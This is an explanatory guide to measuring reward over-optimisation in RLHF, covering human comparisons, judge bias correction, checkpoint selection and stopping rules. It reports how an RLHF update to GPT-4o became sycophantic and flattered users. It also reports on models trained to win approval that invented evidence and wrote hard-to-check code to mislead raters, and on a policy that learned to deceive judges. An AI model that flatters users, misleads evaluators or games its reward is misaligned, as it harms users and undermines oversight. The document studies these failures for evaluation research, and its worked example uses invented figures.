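Human raters can reveal errors that judges and reward models share. A few hundred comparisons can show whether the automated measures still track human preference and how far off they are.

### Human preference against distance

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judgements instead of a gold reward model. They used PPO to train several summarisation policies against a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Different KL penalties left the policies at different distances from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written for their own posts.

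Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually it declined as the predicted reward rose. The paper shows this in a plot without stating the KL at the peak or the size of the decline, but its other figures give a rough scale. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised a policy's KL from 3.8 to 19.0 nats, so a modest change in the penalty can change the KL a lot. The policy that wrote the misspelt summaries described earlier had a KL of 250 nats.

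The two policies behind the paper's main results were at 14 and 18 nats, and people preferred their summaries to the originals about 70% and 61% of the time, respectively. Those policies were trained against later reward models that had been trained on more data, so the same distance may not have been safe with the earlier reward model.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same project, locates the peak by predicted reward instead of KL. The best samples scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. The reward model's training data included very few human examples above that level, which may be why its scores became unreliable there. A team can easily compute the same percentile for its own policy. One experiment isn't enough to justify a stopping rule, but a policy whose typical answer outscores 99% of human ones is a good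 candidate for human evaluation.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how often automatic measures picked the same summary as a labeller when one model had written both:

| Measure | Pairs from the supervised model | Pairs from the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Log-probability under the supervised model | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Length (longer wins) | 56.9% | 55.8% |

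Log-probability was a weak guide to summary quality before RLHF and no better than chance afterwards. This is the supervised model's log-probability for new summaries, not the policy's for known responses, but the result is another reason not to treat likelihood as quality. The labellers also seemed to agree less with one another on the RLHF model's summaries. The agreement rate on those summaries has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, human comparisons become noisier late in a run, when the team most needs them.

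### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can also favour the worse model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

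The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI couldn't check their impression because it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

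OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague objection from a few testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear two days after the release. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of rating to the training reward, so a policy that learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy being agreed with and give a thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good.

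Lambert's *Lecture 9* treats the episode as over-optimisation. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish a curve of quality over training. The new mix of rewards may have favoured sycophancy from the first update, in which case no earlier checkpoint of that run would have been better.

OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and promised to give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in final decisions. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

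A smaller team can do something similar. If a tester says a checkpoint feels off, the team can ask what seems wrong, write it down as a criterion, and have other people compare answers from the old and new checkpoints on that criterion alone. For example, raters may prefer the new checkpoint's answers overall but also pick those answers more often when asked, "Which answer agrees with the user when it shouldn't?"

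### Running a human comparison

Raters should compare two answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them, and each answer should come first for half of the raters so that position bias cancels out. Nobody should rate the same pair twice, because the first reading affects the second.

Raters also need a shared idea of what a good answer is. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues responded by comparing many summaries themselves, discussing where they disagreed, and using the results to write instructions. New labellers did paid practice, with immediate explanations of some of the researchers' choices, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. About 80 contractors worked on the project, and they were paid by the hour rather than by the comparison.

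After this preparation, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Once the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may have come from people giving way to colleagues, but the rise suggests that much of the disagreement came from one person noticing things that another had missed.

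A rater who can't check an answer can only judge how convincing it looks. Checking a summary requires the original document and time to read it, checking code requires a way to run it, and checking medical advice requires medical training. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down their understanding of each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. A similar step would suit any answer that has to make sense without its source.

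Using several raters per prompt makes each verdict more reliable. In the summarisation data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But to calculate a win rate, the team should average the raters' votes instead of taking the majority. If 60% of people prefer the policy's answer on every prompt, the majority of three raters will prefer it on about 65% of prompts, which overstates the policy's lead.

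A fixed number of ratings gives a more precise win rate when spread over more prompts, as with repeated answers from the policy. A reasonable compromise is to collect one rating for most prompts and three or more for a shared subset, to measure how often raters disagree. Stiennon and colleagues did this, drawing 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool.

Raters' standards can drift over a long project. To detect this, most batches in the summarisation project included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones. Neither source changed, so a change in the win rate would have meant that the raters had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. A team that collects ratings for an early checkpoint in March and a late one in June needs this check, or it may mistake a change in the raters' standards for a decline in the policy.

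The team should send raters a larger share of the prompts on which the judge and the independent reward model pick different winners, since at least one of them is wrong by human standards. It should also send a random sample of the prompts on which they agree, to catch any errors they share.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Human ratings can also correct the judge's win rate. Suppose the judge gives the policy a win rate of 62% on 2,000 prompts. People then rate 300 of those prompts, chosen at random, on which the judge gives 61% and the raters give 54%. The judge overrates the policy by 7 points on the shared prompts, so the corrected estimate is

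62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites both it and PPI++, a 2024 refinement. The human ratings remove the judge's average bias, whatever its cause. The judge's other 1,700 verdicts reduce the random error from having human ratings on only 300 prompts.

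The correction doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Let H be 1 if the rater prefers the policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and let J be the same for the judge. If people rate n prompts out of the N that the judge has rated, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(H − J) × (1/n − 1/N) + Var(H)/N.

The estimate from human ratings alone has a variance of Var(H)/n, so the corrected estimate is more precise only if Var(H − J) is smaller than Var(H). The difference H − J is 0 when the judge and the rater agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree, so its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference. Near a win rate of 50%, Var(H) is about 0.25, so the plain correction narrows the interval only if the judge and raters disagree on fewer than about a quarter of prompts. In the example, the exact limit is 0.248 + 0.07², or 25.3%.

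Many judges won't meet that condition. At the 65% agreement found in AlpacaFarm, the judge and the raters would disagree on 35% of prompts, and the plain correction would give a wider interval than using the human ratings alone.

A tuned weight solves this by using only part of the judge's information:

54% + w × (62% − 61%).

With w = 1 this is the plain correction, and with w = 0 it is the human win rate alone. The best weight is Cov(H, J) / Var(J), the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the raters' verdicts from the judge's. The team can calculate it from the 300 shared prompts. The table gives the standard errors for the example at different rates of disagreement:

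| Judge and raters disagree on | Human ratings alone | Plain correction | Tuned weight | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 0.82 |
| 20% | 2.9 points | 2.6 points | 2.4 points | 0.61 |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.51 |
| 35% | 2.9 points | 3.3 points | 2.8 points | 0.30 |

At 20% disagreement, the tuned weight makes 300 human ratings as precise as about 430. At 35%, using the judge adds almost no precision but doesn't reduce it either. The estimate hardly changes in this example, from 55% with the plain correction to 54.6% with a weight of 0.61, because the judge's win rates on the two sets of prompts differ by only one percentage point.

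Another approach estimates the judge's error rates and works backwards from its win rate. Suppose the judge and the raters disagree on 20% of the 300 prompts. The judge then picks the policy's answer on 88% of the prompts where the raters do, and on 29% of those where they don't. The human win rate that would produce a judged win rate of 62% is

(0.62 − 0.29) / (0.88 − 0.29) ≈ 56%.

This method is weak when the judge is close to random guessing, because the denominator approaches zero and dividing by it magnifies every sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches in theory and in simulations, and finds that the choice of method affects the interval's width most when the judge is close to guessing. The tuned weight is the safer default because it falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

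If the team has deliberately sampled more prompts where the judge and the reward model disagree, it must weight the results back to their true proportions. Suppose the two disagree on 500 of the 2,000 prompts. People rate 150 of these and 150 of the other 1,500. The judge overrates the policy by 16 points in the first group and by 4 in the second. The right correction is

0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 points.

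A simple average over the 300 rated prompts would give 10 points and put the win rate at 52% instead of 55%.

Each checkpoint needs its own human ratings, because the judge's bias can grow during training. Suppose the judged win rate rises from 60% to 62% while the judge's bias grows from 2 points to 7. The corrected win rate falls from 58% to 55%, so the policy has got worse. Correcting both checkpoints with the earlier bias would wrongly show a rise from 58% to 60%.

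Three hundred ratings per checkpoint are enough to detect a large bias but not to confirm a 3-point fall, because the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints or comparing their answers directly helps, as it does with judged win rates.

Even a judge with a good record can't perfectly reproduce individual people's preferences, so some human sampling has to continue. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies a system that chooses as it goes which comparisons to send to raters, and uses a judge's predictions to send fewer. The paper proves that if the chance of asking a person shrinks towards zero, the estimated win rates lose their usual guarantee of becoming more precise at a steady rate as data accumulate.

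### When training misleads the raters

Correcting a judge moves its win rate towards the raters' verdicts, which is an improvement only if the raters are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at evaluating answers. They used two tasks with known solutions, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* is by a different group.)

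The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and had people evaluate the answers the models gave before and after training to 250 questions per task. Raters didn't know which model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct decisions.

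| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The abstract gives the increases in false positives as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers 59% more often on QuALITY and 62% more often on APPS. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

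Wen and colleagues rule out some simple explanations. Depending on the setup, error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, so a few gullible people weren't responsible. Raters didn't put in less effort either, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. As a control, they trained models to be correct instead of convincing. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

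The policies had become better at hiding their mistakes. On QuALITY, they invented evidence or quoted selectively from the passage, and they stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. On APPS, they wrote programs that were hard to follow but could pass every test a rater thought of. Reading a handful of answers catches cruder forms of over-optimisation but may not catch this, because the same arguments can convince developers as well as raters.

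The raters' job was hard because they had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. They had to rely on the argument for much of what they knew about the passage. QuALITY's official answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests the task is manageable when people aren't rushed. In the programming experiment, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this to imitate how their raters worked, but it also made the reward easy to exploit. The general reward model is the most worrying case because it was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes and nobody had designed it to be weak. The study didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so it doesn't show how much more time or skill would help.

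Wen and colleagues list four ways that researchers have tried using language models to help raters: breaking the task into smaller parts, generating tests, writing critiques, and having two models argue opposite sides. They cite encouraging results, including findings that debate led to more truthful answers (Khan and colleagues, 2024) and that model-written critiques helped people find bugs (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). But they point out that most of these studies didn't test errors that were subtle and misleading. An aid that finds ordinary bugs may miss those that remain after a model is trained to win human approval. One attempt to bypass the raters used a classifier that read the model's internal activations. This technique had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

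In later work, Zhou's model judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had to write down their own solution first. This suggests a simpler aid for human raters, who could answer the question from the source before they see the policy's argument. Zhou tested only models, so a team should try this with human raters on questions with known answers before relying on it.

A team can measure whether its raters are being misled by mixing questions with known answers into the normal queue at each checkpoint and recording how often raters accept wrong answers. With 50 wrong answers from each of two checkpoints, a rise in acceptance from 41% to 65% would be about 2.5 standard errors. After a rise that large, the team should give raters more time or better tools and repeat the comparison before using their verdicts to correct the judge.

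## Deciding from several measures: a worked example

Suppose a team trains an assistant by reinforcement learning against a reward model and evaluates the starting model and five checkpoints. This table gives invented results for the run:

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Judged win rate | Independent reward | Human win rate | Change in log-probability of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
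| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 58% | 0.5 | | −2 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 64% | 0.8 | 61% | −6 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 66% | 0.8 | 60% | −11 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 67% | 0.6 | 55% | −19 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 66% | 0.3 | | −30 |

The judge compares each checkpoint's answers with the reference model's on 1,000 prompts. Human raters make 1,000 comparisons at each of three checkpoints. The independent reward model shares no preference data or base model with the proxy. The last column is in nats per held-out response.

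### Reading the run

The proxy reward rises at every checkpoint, so choosing by reward would mean picking the last one. Adding the KL curve doesn't help. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls these two curves the standard training dashboard and points out that together they don't show when quality is falling.

The judged win rate climbs quickly to 64% and then hardly moves. The 3-point rise between 15 and 60 nats is within error if the checkpoints answered different prompts, and borderline if they answered the same prompts and the judge's verdicts on them had a correlation of 0.5. Either way, a team relying on the judge would see no reason to reject the checkpoint at 60 nats.

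The independent reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6 between 30 and 60 nats. If these are the standardised gains described earlier, each average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so random error is unlikely to explain the fall. A quadratic in d fitted to the independent scores peaks at about 30 nats and is only 0.07 lower at 15 nats.

The judge and the independent reward model give conflicting results for the later checkpoints, and the human ratings help to decide between them. From 15 to 60 nats, the human win rate falls by 6 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, while the proxy reward rises by 0.8, which is good evidence of over-optimisation by the raters' standard. The judge overrates the policy by 3 points at 15 nats, 6 at 30 and 12 at 60, so correcting its later win rates with the bias measured at 15 nats would hide most of the decline.

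At 60 nats, people still prefer the policy to the reference model 55% of the time. A team that compared only this checkpoint with the reference model would correctly conclude that training had helped, but would miss that an earlier checkpoint was better.

The log-probability of preferred responses keeps falling as quality improves, levels off and then declines, so it doesn't show where quality peaks. The next-token entropy might have given the team a reason to look sooner, but they couldn't have made the choice from it alone.

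### Choosing a checkpoint

The checkpoint at 15 nats is the best choice on this evidence. Its human win rate is only 1 point higher than that of the checkpoint at 30 nats (95% interval −3 to +5 points), and their independent scores are equal. Training from 15 to 30 nats raised the proxy reward by 0.4 without any measurable benefit. It also doubled the KL and widened the gap between the judge and the raters, and both are reasons to choose the earlier checkpoint when quality is otherwise tied.

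Several results could change that choice:

- People prefer the answers from 30 nats in a direct comparison on fresh prompts.
- The later checkpoint is better at the requests that users make most often, even though the averages are equal.
- The earlier checkpoint still gives dangerous answers that the extra training removed.
- Accuracy on questions with known answers fell between 5 and 15 nats, which would suggest that the raters were rewarding persuasive mistakes.

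The true peak may lie between the saved checkpoints. If a few points of quality matter, the team can repeat the run and save more checkpoints between 5 and 30 nats.

### When the measures disagree

The same disagreement can have a harmless cause or a serious one, so a team should test the likely explanations before changing the reward or discarding a checkpoint.

| Pattern | Likeliest causes | Next test |
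|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, judged win rate stays flat | The policy exploits errors in the proxy, or the comparison is too insensitive to detect improvement | Read the answers with the largest gap between proxy and independent scores, then compare the checkpoints directly |
| Judged win rate rises, human win rate stays flat | The judge rewards length, formatting, tone or deception, or there are too few human ratings | Read the answers, try a judge from another model family, and collect more human ratings |
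| Log-probability of preferred responses falls, everything else improves | The policy has moved probability to paraphrases or to better answers | Sample the answers that gained probability and check for lost refusals or other rare failures |
| Judge, independent reward and human ratings rise, verified accuracy falls | The answers have become more persuasive but less correct, or a new answer format has broken the checking program | Check a sample of the program's verdicts by hand, then measure how often judges and raters accept wrong answers |

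When the proxy reward rises but the judged win rate stays at 66%, as in the invented run, a likely explanation is that the policy is exploiting the proxy. If the win rate stays at 96% instead, it may just be near its ceiling, so the team should first try stronger comparison answers.

An implausibly large improvement is another reason to read the answers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the small Llama policy that had learned to deceive judges ranked above the much more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini in creative writing. More judged comparisons would only have made that result look more certain.

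Falling accuracy should take priority over rising preference wherever correctness matters, as it did for the legal reasoning model described earlier. Asking raters how confident they are may not reveal the problem. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters gave a confidence level with each verdict, and they accepted wrong answers with high confidence more often after the model was trained with RLHF. The payment scheme discouraged raters from answering "50%", so the levels are not reliable probabilities, but the result is still a reason not to treat confident verdicts as correct.

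### Automatic stopping

A team running many jobs can't watch every curve. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for shared computing clusters. When a job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the system stops the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives its processors to other jobs.

The researchers tested the rule only on simulated jobs. Each simulation had 200 jobs, and in the main experiment 80% were RLHF. They gave about 60% of the RLHF jobs a quality curve that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. The other RLHF jobs kept improving, apart from random noise.

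| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop (two falls in the evaluation score) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Every RLHF job stops halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising jobs that the rule stopped. The loss-based rule was no more precise than stopping every RLHF job, because the simulated loss levelled off in both good and bad runs. The false-positive rates appear to include other kinds of fine-tuning among the healthy jobs. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's false-positive rate would be a little over 2%.

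These results show that the rule works when quality follows the assumed curves, but not how often it works in real training. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on recorded training runs. Even in simulation, noise in the evaluation score weakens the rule. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.12 lowered precision from 91.3% to 81.1% and recall from 88.9% to 69.6%.

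A plateau is a harder case than the healthy jobs in the simulation, which kept improving. If true quality is constant and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the rule would stop such a run about 77% of the time. Stopping saves compute if the plateau is permanent, but it is a mistake if quality was about to improve again.

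The number of evaluations also matters. With an evaluation every 15% of training, a version of the stopping rule that waited for four falls almost never stopped a job, because few evaluations were left after the peak. The usual version, which waits for two falls, saved 24% of the planned compute with an evaluation every 5% of training, but less than 1% with one every 30%.

Requiring a minimum fall makes the rule less sensitive to noise. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a similar rule to date the start of exploitation in real reinforcement learning runs against model judges. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice each. The study counts exploitation as started when the share of answers that are wrong, use a particular loophole and fool the judge is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations. Five points is 10 of the 200 answers,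 so one or two odd verdicts alone can't trigger the rule. The rule depends on known solutions, which most open-ended requests don't have.

A stopping rule can't correct for a misleading measure. In the invented run, EvalStop would never stop training if it used the judge's win rate, which falls only once. If it used the independent reward, which falls at 60 and 100 nats, it would stop training at 100, and the best saved checkpoint would be the one at 15 or 30.

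Some evidence from real training suggests that automatic stopping can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. The resulting policy had a higher GPT-4 win rate than one trained without early stopping, and also beat one trained with a KL penalty. The paper used GPT-4 both to identify reward hacking and to judge the policies, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would prefer the earlier checkpoint.

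A rule based on training loss has a further problem in methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy has no differences to learn from and the main part of the loss is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against reading this as convergence. It also estimates that the curves in its runs lagged behind the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. A decline may have started earlier than the curve suggests, so a team should keep checkpoints from well before an alarm.

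The safest response to an alarm is to pause the run and evaluate recent checkpoints on fresh prompts. If the fall doesn't recur, training can resume.

### Keeping one test for the end

A team that repeatedly uses the same measure to select checkpoints is optimising for that measure, even if it never serves as a training reward. Each selection favours checkpoints that scored well by luck or because of the evaluator's systematic errors. Testing on fresh prompts removes the luck, but only a different evaluator can reveal the errors.

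The earlier example of this luck assumed ten equally good checkpoints. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that also covers checkpoints of different quality. When the selection prompts are fresh and the true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the highest measured score exceeds its true value on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are checkpoints. Suppose the true win rates of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then σ is 2.5, h² is 0.64 and κ is 1.54, so the winning score is about 1.4 points too high on average.

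Accepting every update that raises the score can be worse. If an update lowers true quality by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured score will still rise about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about half a point, although the policy has lost a full point of true quality.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in 75 runs that trained models on example answers, mostly in mathematics. They chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Choosing by the log-probability of held-out answers gave accuracy 0.76 points below the final checkpoint's.

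These were not RLHF runs, and the final checkpoint was often a reasonable choice. In an over-optimised run, the final checkpoint may be much worse than an earlier one, so selecting a checkpoint can help. The experiment still shows that any apparent benefit from selection needs a separate test.

The same error can change which system a team releases. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied searches for better prompts across 11 language models. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to choose it, average scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Scoring this way correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 109 of 176 comparisons. Their alternative, which repeatedly splits the questions between selection and evaluation, was right in 167. The comparison favours their alternative because the reference used the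 same selection rule.

In the invented run, the team could set aside 1,000 prompts and a new group of raters until it has chosen the checkpoint at 15 nats. It would then compare that checkpoint once with the reference model and once with the last checkpoint. If the result is disappointing and the team chooses again, those prompts will have influenced the choice, so the next final test will need new ones.

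### What to report

A paper that claims no over-optimisation should report enough for readers to see how large a decline it could have missed:

- The full training curve, including the starting model and checkpoints beyond the chosen one, with the KL estimate and sampling settings. The proxy reward or other training measure should still be improving, since otherwise the run provides little test of over-optimisation.
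- The judge's exact version and prompt, the comparison answers, and the treatment of order and ties. Raw and length-adjusted win rates belong here, with the number of prompts and confidence intervals.
- The source of every evaluator, including any overlap with the proxy in preference data or base model.
- Human comparisons of early and late checkpoints, with the raters' instructions, time limits and means of checking the answers. Tasks with known answers should also have accuracy curves.
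- Separate results for important kinds of request and a count of serious failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks alongside held-out human judgments.
- The number of runs, random seeds and settings tried, including those that the researchers abandoned.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, fixed before the final test, and the chosen checkpoint's results against both the starting model and the last checkpoint on unused prompts.
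- Sample answers from every checkpoint, including random ones and those with the largest disagreements between measures.

The claim should state the range of training it covers and the size of decline that the evidence rules out. With 1,000 independent human comparisons at each of two checkpoints, equal win rates near 60% would still be compatible with a true fall of about 4 points. These results would support a claim that the study found no fall larger than about 4 points up to 60 nats, as judged by these raters, but not a claim that the method doesn't over-optimise.
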